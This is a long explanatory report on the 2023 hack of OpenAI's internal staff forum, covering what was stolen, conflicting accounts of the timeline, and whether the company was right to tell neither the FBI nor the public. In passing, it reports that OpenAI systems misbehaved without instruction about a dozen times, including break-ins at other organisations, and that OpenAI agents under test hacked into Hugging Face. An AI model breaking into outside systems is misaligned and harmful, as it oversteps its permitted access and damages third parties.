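# The 2023 OpenAI internal forum breach and why AI labs do or do not disclose security incidents

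## What happened at OpenAI in 2023, and which ideas are needed to judge it?

In early 2023 a hacker broke into the internal messaging system of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and took details of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board of directors, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, and they made no public announcement. The public learned of the breach on 4 July 2024, when The New York Times published an account from two people familiar with it. The Star also ran the account, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

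The executives saw no need to report the breach more widely because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was, they believed, a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Some employees feared that a hostile state, especially China, could also steal the company's technology. Kevin Townsend, in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, considered the breach itself relatively insignificant but took the wider concern about security seriously. Who is right depends on what the hacker took, whether the hacker was acting for someone else, and who outside the company had a right to know.

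### OpenAI in spring 2023

OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing both competition and the safety implications of large models. Researchers who build such a model have to discuss these details with one another, so the staff forum was a likely place to find them. A later Reuters investigation, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), found that the outsider took details about GPT-4.

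The company was private, with no shares on a stock exchange, and its legal form was unusual. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) described this as a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter came before their financial stake.

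OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the corporate structure from late 2022, showing that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft and several venture capital firms. According to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*, Microsoft had no board seat even after raising its commitment to $13 billion. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and one investor told Fortune that investors had heard nothing beforehand.

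This structure made the report to the board more significant than it would have been at many start-ups. The directors could overrule or replace the executives, and they answered to a mission, while most boards answer to shareholders. But the two groups overlapped. By November 2023, three of the board's six members were senior executives of the company, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*.

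OpenAI changed this form on 28 October 2025, when its chair announced that it had completed a recapitalisation (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The for-profit is now a public benefit corporation, which must legally advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit and held a 26% stake in it when the recapitalisation closed.

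### What a thief can take from an AI lab

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Producing them through training is very expensive, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined how to protect them in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. A thief who has the weights can use the model at once and retrain it for other purposes without doing any research. The lab loses its exclusive hold on a product, and other people may also be harmed, because the thief can run the model without the guardrails that companies add to their own applications.

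The potential harm to the public depends on what the model can do. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else obtained it. That answer is now out of date. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, counted a dozen or so incidents in which OpenAI's systems misbehaved without instruction, including break-ins or attempted break-ins at other organisations.

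Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how a model is designed and trained, and a thief can steal them without the weights. RAND researchers call this knowledge "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) divides it by stage into methods for training a model (such as its architecture or a way of cleaning data), methods for improving it after the main training, and methods for running it more cheaply or getting better results from it. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Someone who stole that technique before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

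"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. On that average, a rival who acquired a full year of a leading lab's methods could match the lab's results with about a third of the computing power they would otherwise need. A training recipe is of little use without chips, data and engineers, though a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. Some secrets lose their value within weeks, others only after years.

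A lab can lock its model weights away on a few servers, but its methods are spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Experts at RAND's workshop thought some methods were so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call. A staff forum can therefore hold valuable secrets even though the models are stored elsewhere. If those secrets are stolen, the lab loses directly because its commercial lead shrinks, and its home country may also lose if the methods reach a rival state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether society as a whole loses when general methods spread, and they leave the question open. Customers don't have to change their passwords when a lab loses a training method, which is one reason such thefts are easy to keep quiet.

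Source code is the text of the programs a lab uses to train, test and serve its models. It overlaps with algorithmic secrets, since a method has to become code before anyone can use it. Five people told Reuters, in a report that NDTV carried, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository and that anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects. The company replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict access controls and that the shared one does not hold the weights. Theft of code hurts the lab as theft of its methods does. It can also hurt users, because an attacker can search the code for flaws and use them to break into the service. OpenAI told Business Insider that the 2023 intrusion had not affected any source code repositories (*OpenAI's latest reputation problem*, 2024).

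A leak of customers' personal data mainly harms people outside the company. Such data include names, contact details and, for a chatbot, whatever users have typed into it. In the same week as the Times story, Fortune (2024) reported that the Mac version of ChatGPT had stored conversations as plain text, which an intruder could have read with no effort, until OpenAI encrypted them. The rewards OpenAI offers for reports of security flaws give some idea of how seriously it now takes such exposure. In examples it published in November 2026, a hypothetical flaw that exposed other people's conversations could earn its finder $171,925, compared with $51,577 for one that let an attacker take over an account with a single click, according to Volný's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*. Customers need to know about a leak to protect themselves from it,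 even in part.

These categories are not always separate in practice. Independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that in 2026 they had found bugs at OpenAI that let them view employees' internal communications, and other weaknesses that would have let them see the company's code and users' chat logs. A lab that finds an intruder in one system has to find out whether the intruder reached the others before it can say whom the breach harmed.

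### Whom a lab can tell, and who may tell instead

A company that discovers a breach can disclose it in three ways. Internal disclosure means telling employees or directors. Employees can then stop posting sensitive material in an exposed channel and press for better security, and directors can order changes or remove the people responsible. A confidential report means telling a government body without making the matter public. Law enforcement can investigate the intruder and compare the case with others, and a regulator can check whether the company has met its legal duties. Public disclosure means telling customers, investors or the public, including through a notice sent only to the people whose data the intruder took. In 2023 OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but made no confidential report or public disclosure.

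A confidential report or public disclosure is mandatory if a law requires it and voluntary if not. A reporting law has to specify which breaches must be reported, to whom and how soon. A company may disclose a breach voluntarily to get help from investigators, warn other likely targets or keep its customers' trust. The distinction matters when judging OpenAI's silence, because a company that breaks a legal duty to report can be criticised on different grounds from one that lawfully stays silent.

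Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Establishing for whom is usually harder, because a named individual may act alone, take orders from a government or look for a buyer afterwards. The method of entry is a poor guide to who was responsible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five classes, from one person with a few days and at most $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The experts they consulted judged that even the weakest class could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems or an employee's misplaced trust. Government hackers can use the same openings, so a simple break-in does not prove that the attacker was an amateur.

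The exposure probability of a breach is the chance that it becomes public even though the company keeps it quiet, whether through staff, the press, a victim or the attacker. A newspaper reported OpenAI's breach about fifteen months after the all-hands meeting, using information from people who knew of the incident and spoke on condition of anonymity.

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a board, an authority or the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who sent the directors a memo about weak security after the breach, fits this definition regardless of his later dismissal. The Times's two sources may also fit it, though their employment and motives are not public. Companies can discourage such reports with non-disparagement agreements, in which workers promise not to criticise their employer. A former employee who has signed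 one may hesitate to describe a security failure even when no customer, investor or official has heard of it.

### Timeline, March 2023 to November 2026

The hacker's entry, in early 2023, has no published exact date.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | OpenAI published its report on GPT-4. | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| April 2023 | Executives told staff about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting. | The Star |
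| Later in 2023 | Aschenbrenner shared his security memo with some board members. | NDTV |
| November 2023 | The board dismissed Altman, who soon returned. | WABE |
| April 2024 | OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. | Business Insider |
| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner gave his account of the dismissal on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. | SecurityWeek |
| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times reported the intrusion. | SecurityWeek |
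| October 2024 | Dane Stuckey joined OpenAI as chief information security officer. | NDTV |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI announced its new corporate structure. | Taylor |
| January 2026 | A jury convicted a former Google employee on charges of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China. | NDTV |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI agents under test hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. | NDTV |
| July 2026 | Researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems. | NDTV |
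| August 2026 | OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. | NDTV |
| 29 September 2026 | The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored security warnings from staff. | Frenkel and colleagues |
| 13 October 2026 | The Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. | NDTV |
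| Late October 2026 | The start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and Slack channels. | NDTV |
| 2 November 2026 | OpenAI announced a new round of security testing with Cathedral Systems. | Volný |
| 4 November 2026 | Newspapers carried the Reuters report on years of internal security warnings at OpenAI. | Reuters |

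## What is known about the intrusion, and what is not?

Nearly all the public facts about the intrusion come from investigations by The New York Times in July 2024 and Reuters in November 2026. OpenAI has confirmed some of these facts in short statements. Most other articles from July 2024 repeat the Times, so they add little evidence.

### What the Times and Reuters found

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the full Times story as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The story's two unnamed sources said that the hacker took design details from the staff forum but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. If they are right, the hacker learned about OpenAI's models but did not obtain the models themselves.

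Reuters added that the details concerned GPT-4. It named no source for this, although it attributed the previous sentence, about Aschenbrenner's memo, to three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company, according to the copy of the Reuters story on NDTV. In the reply as reported, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that the hacker took details of GPT-4.

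The two accounts are compatible. Slack is a workplace messaging program with channels organized by topic, so the "forum" in the Times was probably one or more of these channels. The reference to GPT-4 is also plausible, because OpenAI had reportedly finished the main stage of training it in 2022. By early 2023 staff had a largely settled design to discuss, whether the hacker got in before or after the model's release in March.

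OpenAI's reply is only partly reassuring. Company-wide channels would normally hold less sensitive material than closed project channels, but five people told Reuters that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Some employees worried that a motivated outsider could find crucial information there. OpenAI and one of the five said the company has restricted access to sensitive work, but Reuters gave no date for the change. If it came after the intrusion, "only company-wide channels" could still have included a good deal of research.

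### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters when the Times story appeared, according to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication. But its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois had already commented in the Times, referring to the incident as one "which we addressed and shared with our board before he [Aschenbrenner] joined the company". A spokesperson gave a fuller confirmation in Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, saying that the company had told its board and employees in 2023 and had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue". Jackson received almost the same sentence by email.

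The table sorts the main claims by who stands behind them.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The intrusion happened, and OpenAI told its board and staff. | OpenAI, to Fox Business |
| OpenAI found and fixed the flaw behind it. | OpenAI, to Fox Business and Jackson |
| The intrusion did not affect source code repositories. | OpenAI, to Business Insider |
| The hacker reached only company-wide Slack channels. | OpenAI, to Reuters |
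| The hacker took design details from a staff forum. | Two unnamed people, to the Times |
| The hacker did not enter the systems that house and build the AI. | Two unnamed people, to the Times |
| The hacker took no customer or partner information. | Two unnamed people, to the Times |
| The all-hands meeting took place in April 2023. | Two unnamed people, to the Times |
| Executives believed that the hacker was a private individual. | The Times, which names no source for it |
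| OpenAI did not inform law enforcement. | The Times, which names no source for it |
| The details concerned GPT-4. | Reuters, which names no source for it |

If the hacker reached only Slack channels, as OpenAI told Reuters, then the model weights and training systems were safe, as the two unnamed people had said. But the only sources for what the hacker did not reach are OpenAI and people close to it. Their claims depend on the company's own access records, and neither the Times nor Reuters mentions an outside investigator who checked them.

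### What is still unknown

The intrusion happened in "early" 2023, in or before April, but the exact date and the length of the hacker's access are not public. OpenAI may have told its staff within days of the break-in, or the hacker may have been reading messages since January. Even one evening's access could have exposed months of discussion, because Slack keeps old messages searchable unless a company deletes them.

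OpenAI's phrase "underlying security issue" implies that the hacker used some weakness, but it could refer to a stolen password, a badly configured account or a software flaw. Each needs a different fix, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's fix was enough.

The hacker's name, nationality and motive are not public. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual, but it isn't clear from the Times report whether they knew who the person was or had only found no sign of government involvement.

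It is unclear what the hacker took. "Details about GPT-4" could mean the full method for training it or a few remarks about its size. The hacker may have copied whole channels or only read them. Neither the Times nor Reuters reports whether the material went to anyone else, and any buyer or government that received it would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Errors in the coverage

Several articles from July 2024 got details wrong, including the date of the breach. *Hacker infiltrated OpenAI’s messaging system and ‘stole details’ about AI tech* (Bedigan, 2024) put the breach "earlier this year", meaning 2024, but also said executives told staff about it in April 2023, so the year must be wrong. Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?* dated the hack to April 2023, which the Times gives as the date of the all-hands meeting. Using the meeting's date for the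 hack hides the fact that we don't know how long after the intrusion staff heard of it.

Other articles differ from the Times on what the hacker took or who said so. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker was believed to have exposed no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. The Times article supports only the claim about customer data, and a hacker who took design details could well have learned something about algorithms. SecurityWeek attributed to OpenAI the claim that no customer or partner information was stolen, but the Times attributed it to the two unnamed people.

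Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* attributes the phrase "major security incident" to the Times, but the phrase does not appear in the Times article. Aschenbrenner had used it on a podcast a month earlier, though it is uncertain whether he was talking about the same event.

The forum breach is also easy to confuse with a ChatGPT failure from the same spring. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a bug in an open-source library that may have exposed some users' payment information. OpenAI announced that incident publicly and notified the affected users.

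### The conflict of dates

Three accounts of the breach and Aschenbrenner's memo are inconsistent about the order of events. The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach. Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined. In Patel's podcast interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Aschenbrenner said that he wrote the memo in 2023 and shared it with a few colleagues and members of the leadership. He said that "a major security incident occurred" a few weeks later, which prompted him to show the memo to a couple of board members.

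He gave this order of events before the Times reported any hack. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* repeated it the day after the interview appeared. If Bourgeois is right about when he joined, the forum breach cannot have happened weeks after he wrote an internal memo as an employee.

Readers of some newspapers could not have noticed the problem. The Star's version, for example, cuts off Bourgeois's statement just before the words about when he joined.

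Neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI gave his exact starting date. He went to OpenAI after his previous employer, the foundation Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022 along with the business of its funder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Patel said that the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, "had just started" and that Aschenbrenner was part of the initial team. Aschenbrenner did not correct him. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. That date does not establish when he arrived, since a company can hire people for a team before announcing it.

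A better clue is his remark that he lost his job "right before my cliff", the date on which an employee's first block of shares vests. At technology companies, this is usually one year after the employee starts. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, so if his cliff was the usual one, he started in the spring of 2023, around the time of the all-hands meeting or soon after it. This is an estimate, because he did not say how long his cliff was, but it agrees with Bourgeois's statement.

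According to a footnote on the words "major security incident" in the transcript, "the previous linked item here" was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. So someone had linked those words to the wrong event and later removed the link. Patel's page no longer shows what the link pointed to, and what the footnote implies depends on when the link was added. If it was there when the interview came out in June 2024, it pointed to some other event, because the forum breach was not yet public. If someone added it after 4 July, it may well have pointed to the Times story, and the footnote would be a denial that Aschenbrenner meant the forum breach. An archived copy of the page could show when the link was added.

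There are three ways to make sense of all this.

The least likely of the three explanations is that Aschenbrenner joined earlier than OpenAI said, wrote his memo in the first months of 2023 and then saw the forum breach happen. This fits the order of events he gave. But OpenAI would have had to give the Times a false account that its own personnel records could easily disprove, and his vesting cliff would have had to be longer than usual.

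Another possible explanation is that there was a second incident later in 2023. The statements by Aschenbrenner and OpenAI can both be literally true only if this happened. It would also explain when he went to the board, since he would have had more reason to alarm the directors about a new break-in than about one they already knew of. Transformer reported that he was dismissed "several months" after being warned for going to the board, which is consistent with a warning in the second half of 2023. However, the Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on the podcast, and Bourgeois answered as though he had been describing that breach. Her answer is weak evidence against a second incident, because a spokesperson asked about one breach has no reason to mention another. Neither the Times nor Reuters reports a second intrusion that year, even though Reuters spoke to five people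 about years of security problems at the company.

The remaining possibility is that he responded late to the forum breach. He would have joined shortly after the all-hands meeting, written his memo, and then learned of the breach from colleagues. "Occurred" would then be a loose way of saying that he heard about it, an easy slip in a conversation of more than four hours. This fits Bourgeois's statement, the estimated starting date, and Reuters's report that he shared the memo with some board members "later that year", after the hack.

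The evidence slightly favours the view that Aschenbrenner was responding late to the one known hack when he approached the board, mainly because two separate newsrooms linked his approach to that hack. A second incident remains a serious possibility. If one occurred, the public knows almost nothing about it, and the GPT-4 details that Reuters mentioned may have been lost then rather than in the forum breach. If the forum breach was the only incident, Aschenbrenner was not at the company when it happened and knows of it only second-hand.

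### What stolen design discussions are worth

Anyone who read the staff's discussions of GPT-4's design in early 2023 would have learned details that OpenAI left out of its published report and that most competitors were still guessing at.

Such knowledge mostly helps a rival by letting it skip many of the experiments that fail. Aschenbrenner told Patel that some ideas in the field "seem a little dumb but work" and that there are many details to get right. He estimated in 2024 that it would take between six months and three years to work out how to make models reason at length before answering. A competitor who learned the successful approach from a staff forum could have saved much of that time.

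A single method can be very valuable. Aschenbrenner cited OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method whose basic idea would easily fit in a Slack message. In that work, the method improved people's ratings of a model's answers by about as much as making the model 100 times larger. The comparison covers only which answers people preferred, so the method did not make a small model as capable as a large one in every respect.

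Competitors can also use discussions for planning, because they can learn from them what a lab will release next, which problems it is stuck on and which engineers solved the previous ones. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that attackers want AI companies' technical research and commercial information as well as their models.

A state can use the same material to help its own companies, and it may also be interested in the people at the lab. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A staff forum could hold similar information, though neither the Times nor Reuters reports that the 2023 hacker took any. Documents alone can evidently be valuable enough for someone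 to risk prison, since the former Google employee convicted in January 2026 had faced charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information on behalf of China.

Without the weights, however, a thief would have had to train a new model. Aschenbrenner cited a rumour that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and estimated that such a cluster would cost roughly $500 million to build. A private individual could not have done that. Even a well-funded rival would have had to work out whatever the staff had left unsaid, because colleagues rarely write out what they all know.

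Some organisations could have made use of the stolen design details. The Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese companies were building systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. But a lab that close behind has already worked out much of the design and so gains less from stealing it. Meta was also giving its own designs away at the time, which further narrowed the gap between OpenAI's knowledge and public knowledge. Daniela Amodei doubted that the theft of Anthropic's technology would do great harm, but said it might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road", a possibility she called speculative.

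The likely benefit to a company or state that could already train large models was saved time, which might have been a few weeks or more than a year. The amount depends on which posts the hacker read and whether anyone with a computing cluster ever saw them.

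## Why did OpenAI not tell the FBI or the public, and do its reasons hold?

The reasons for OpenAI's silence come from the Times's sources, not from the company. OpenAI told the Times and Fox Business that it had dealt with the problem and whom it had informed, and it told Reuters which channels the hacker had reached, but it did not explain in these statements why it informed nobody else. According to the full Times story, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought that national security was not at stake, since they took the hacker for someone acting privately, with "no known ties" to another state.

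The Times then reports, without giving a reason, that the company did not inform the FBI or anyone else in law enforcement. Fox Business wrote that the executives did not tell federal agencies because of their view of the hacker. This is the natural reading of the Times story, but Fox Business was summarising that story and cited no source of its own. The executives may have had other reasons, such as legal advice or a wish to avoid distraction in the weeks around GPT-4's release.

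### No customer or partner data

The lack of customer data in the breach is a fair reason for not notifying customers. Knowing that someone had read staff discussions about model design would have given them nothing to act on. At most, they would have learned something about how well OpenAI guarded its systems, including the ones that held their conversations. A business deciding whether to put confidential documents into ChatGPT might have wanted to know that, but a break-in at a messaging system is only indirect evidence about the safety of customer records.

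The absence of customer data is not a reason to keep the breach from the police. Breaking into a company's messaging system is a crime whatever the intruder reads there. In 2018 guidance, the U.S. Department of Justice advised any organisation that suspects a crime behind a cyber incident to contact law enforcement "as soon as practicable", with no exception for cases without customer data. Unpublished details of GPT-4 were also trade secrets, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *The Benefits and Risks of Notifying Law Enforcement*, the FBI and the Secret Service treat protecting corporate trade secrets as part of their mission.

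The Justice Department's guidance lists four groups to notify: people inside the organisation, federal responders, regulators and other potential victims. OpenAI told people inside the organisation. Whether there were other potential victims depends on the "underlying security issue", which the company has not described. If the flaw was in another firm's software, that firm and its other customers needed to know, though a private message to the firm would have been enough.

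### Attribution without investigators

The executives' view of the national security risk depended on who they believed the hacker was. A company investigating alone can examine its own records, which may show the account the hacker used, the times of access and the internet address the connection came from. The address often doesn't identify the hacker because, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains, many intruders route their connections through computers they have already broken into. The company can ask the owner of such a computer for help, but it would probably break the law if it accessed the computer without permission.

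Federal investigators can follow the trail further. With subpoenas, court orders and search warrants, they can get data from the businesses whose services the intruder used, and they can ask foreign police for help when the trail leaves the United States. The FBI says in a handout for companies that it has cyber specialists posted around the world and that partners abroad can help find stolen data or identify a perpetrator.

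Investigators may also know the intruder already. According to Morrison Foerster, an agency has often been tracking a group before a new victim calls, and can share unpublished information about an attack's source and likely purpose. Reports from several victims also let the FBI connect incidents that look unrelated from inside any one company. Someone who looks like a lone hobbyist in OpenAI's logs might turn out to be part of a campaign once other companies' logs are included. *Cyber incidents*, a paper by Laufman and three other lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division, points out that the department can draw on the intelligence agencies as well.

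OpenAI could have hired a private incident-response firm for some of this help. These firms investigate many break-ins and keep their own records of hacking groups, though they cannot get a search warrant. Neither the Times nor Reuters reports whether OpenAI hired one.

How far to trust the executives' belief depends on how they reached it. If the hacker had contacted the company or used a traceable account, the executives may have had a name and a plausible motive. If they had merely found no sign of a government, "no known ties" was weak evidence that no ties existed, since a competent state hacker tries to leave no such sign.

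Even if the hacker was a private individual, as OpenAI believed, that person could still have sold the material or been working for someone. In February 2017, for example, US prosecutors indicted two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service and two criminal hackers for breaking into Yahoo and stealing information about more than 500 million accounts. Ilia Kolochenko told ITPro that mercenaries and state-backed criminal groups were "aggressively targeting" AI companies, but he gave no example, and he has an interest in the threat because he runs a security company.

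The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 also shows how hard it can be to tell a private actor from a state one. According to Reuters, a Saudi royal had been trying to hire the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia, and the two were often in touch. No court has yet tested the case against him. But an investigator who knew only what he is accused of doing inside the building could not have told whether he was acting for himself, a prospective employer or a state.

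Private hackers do sometimes steal for status or amusement, and OpenAI's executives may have had good grounds for thinking that their hacker was one of these. Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included some teenagers, broke into a string of well-known companies. The FBI was not aware of the group selling the data it stole, according to BleepingComputer's *Lapsus$ hackers took SIM swapping attacks to the next level*, which summarised a federal board's review. However, the FBI could offer a view on Lapsus$ because it had looked into the group. The same review recommended that companies report attacks to federal responders more promptly, according to the technology news site MeriTalk.

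Even if the executives identified the hacker correctly and the hacker showed the material to nobody, their reasoning has another weakness. They judged the threat by the one intruder they had found. If a private individual could get into the forum, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too, perhaps earlier and without anyone noticing. Kolochenko thought there was a strong possibility of other incidents. Five people told Reuters that some staff believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology "with relative ease". OpenAI could search its own logs for other intruders, but the FBI could have compared the findings with the methods of known state groups.

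All of this was easiest to check right after the breach. The FBI urges companies to call as soon as they discover an intrusion, because electronic evidence disappears over time. When the Times published its story in July 2024, some of the records outside OpenAI that could have identified the hacker were probably already gone.

### How dangerous the secrets were

OpenAI's strongest defence is that the stolen material could not have done much harm in anyone's hands, because the hacker took descriptions of a model, not the model itself. The Times story, as printed in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, supports this view. It found little evidence that the AI of 2024 posed a significant risk to national security, and it cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. It also reported experts' view that the serious dangers were still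 years or even decades away. Daniela Amodei made a similar argument about what would happen if Anthropic's designs were stolen. Meta was publishing its own designs because it believed that current dangers were slim and that outside engineers would find and fix problems.

These opinions date from a year after OpenAI's decision, when the leading models were better than the original GPT-4. If informed people still saw little danger in 2024, the executives were hardly reckless to think the same in 2023. Much of the reassurance comes from companies that sell or release AI, but the view was common at the time, and it would be unfair to judge the decision by what models can do in 2026.

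The studies and Amodei's main answer concern misuse, meaning what a criminal or terrorist could do with a model. Some OpenAI employees had a different worry, that a rival state could use the company's methods to build stronger systems, which might one day threaten American security. A model no more dangerous than a search engine can still contain the methods for building its successor. Amodei allowed for this when she said a theft might help a bad actor later on. Meta's example also does little to address this worry, because Meta was giving away its own designs, while OpenAI's were unpublished and many people considered OpenAI the leader.

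OpenAI kept GPT-4's design out of its technical report partly for safety reasons, yet around the same time its executives concluded that the theft of details about its technology did not threaten national security. Both positions can be right, because publication gives a method to everyone, while a theft may give it to one person who does nothing with it. But then the executives' conclusion again depends on who the hacker was and whom they knew. OpenAI's other reason for withholding the design was competition, and if that was the main one, the executives may have seen the breach chiefly as a commercial loss.

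The company now describes the stakes differently. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, told Reuters in 2026 that protecting OpenAI's technology, data and people was "a matter of national importance". That statement reflects three more years of progress in AI and does not prove that the executives misjudged GPT-4, but it shows how quickly a private company's estimate of national security risk can go out of date. Officials were better placed than OpenAI to know which foreign governments were looking for such material in 2023, and a confidential report would have let them make their own estimate.

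### What a call to the FBI costs and brings

Companies have real reasons to hesitate before reporting a breach to law enforcement. Morrison Foerster warns that once an agency opens an investigation, the victim no longer controls its scope or direction. When the investigation's needs conflict with the company's, the investigation usually comes first. Investigators may ask for information from engineers who are still repairing the damage. They may also look at the company's own conduct, and in some circumstances they may pass what they learn to regulators, who can open their own inquiries. The agency might announce the investigation or file charges that identify the victim.

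The U.S. Department of Justice calls fears of disruption and reputational harm "misplaced". It says that investigators try to avoid taking systems offline, usually coordinate public statements with the victim and do not routinely give evidence to regulators. The department and the law firm Morrison Foerster disagree less than they seem to, because "not routinely" allows for the exceptions that worry the firm's clients. The department has an interest in getting more reports, and the firm sells advice on whether to make them. But even Morrison Foerster, after setting out all the risks, finds that companies that weigh the question benefit from working with law enforcement more often than not.

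OpenAI might have feared that a report would spread its secrets further, but it would not have had to hand over the stolen discussions. The FBI asks for information such as the logs of the affected machines, a timeline, how the company detected the incident and what it has done since. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators often need only technical data to trace the intruder, and they may accept a summary or an interview instead of a full forensic report. FBI officials have offered to take anonymised information in some cases, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's account of a meeting with them, *FBI Cyber Officials Suggest Best Practices And Potential Benefits Of Promptly Reporting* (2026), but it is uncertain whether they would have done so in 2023.

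OpenAI had already risked a leak by describing the incident to its staff at an all-hands meeting. Telling a few FBI investigators, who must handle case files as sensitive information, would have added little to that risk. A prosecution was the more serious danger to secrecy, because charges against the hacker might have revealed that OpenAI was the victim. But the FBI would first have had to find someone to charge, and OpenAI would then also have learned much more about where its secrets went.

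The benefits are harder to measure. The figures that FBI officials quoted at the meeting, from an IBM report, cover ransomware, in which attackers typically lock a victim's files and demand payment:

| Ransomware victims, as reported by Barnes & Thornburg | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Share that involved law enforcement in 2024 | 53% |
| Share that involved law enforcement in 2025 | 40% |
| Average reduction in time to contain the breach when they did | 16 days |
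| Average saving when they did, excluding any ransom | about $1 million |

Even for ransomware, these averages may overstate how much the FBI helps, because companies that call it may be better prepared in other ways. They are of little use for judging how much it could help after a theft of ideas. OpenAI says it had found and fixed the flaw, and none of the reports mentions a ransom demand. The FBI's best-documented service is freezing fraudulent bank transfers, which it did in 58% of cases in 2025, but information that someone has already read can't be recovered that way.

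A company also cannot count on the FBI to do much with a report. *The U.S. Is Less Prepared to Fight Cybercrime Than It Could Be*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes internal limits that keep agencies from making full use of what victims tell them. Agencies also lack a shared definition of cybercrime. GAO notes that some businesses stay silent to protect their reputation. OpenAI could reasonably have expected a report to produce nothing. But it would have given up some staff time and a little control for a modest chance of learning that the hacker had a buyer or was working for a government.

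### Which reasons hold

OpenAI's reasons for not telling the public mostly hold. Customers had nothing to protect themselves against, and the stolen material could not harm the public directly. Capable hackers would also have learned from an announcement that OpenAI's staff discussed valuable secrets on a forum that one private individual had managed to enter. Fixing the flaw removed only part of that risk if much of the research documentation stayed on Slack, as it did at some point in these years. Once the flaw was fixed, OpenAI could have published a short notice without technical detail, which would have helped business customers and policymakers judge the company's security. Leaving aside what the law required, withholding one was still defensible in the spring of 2023.

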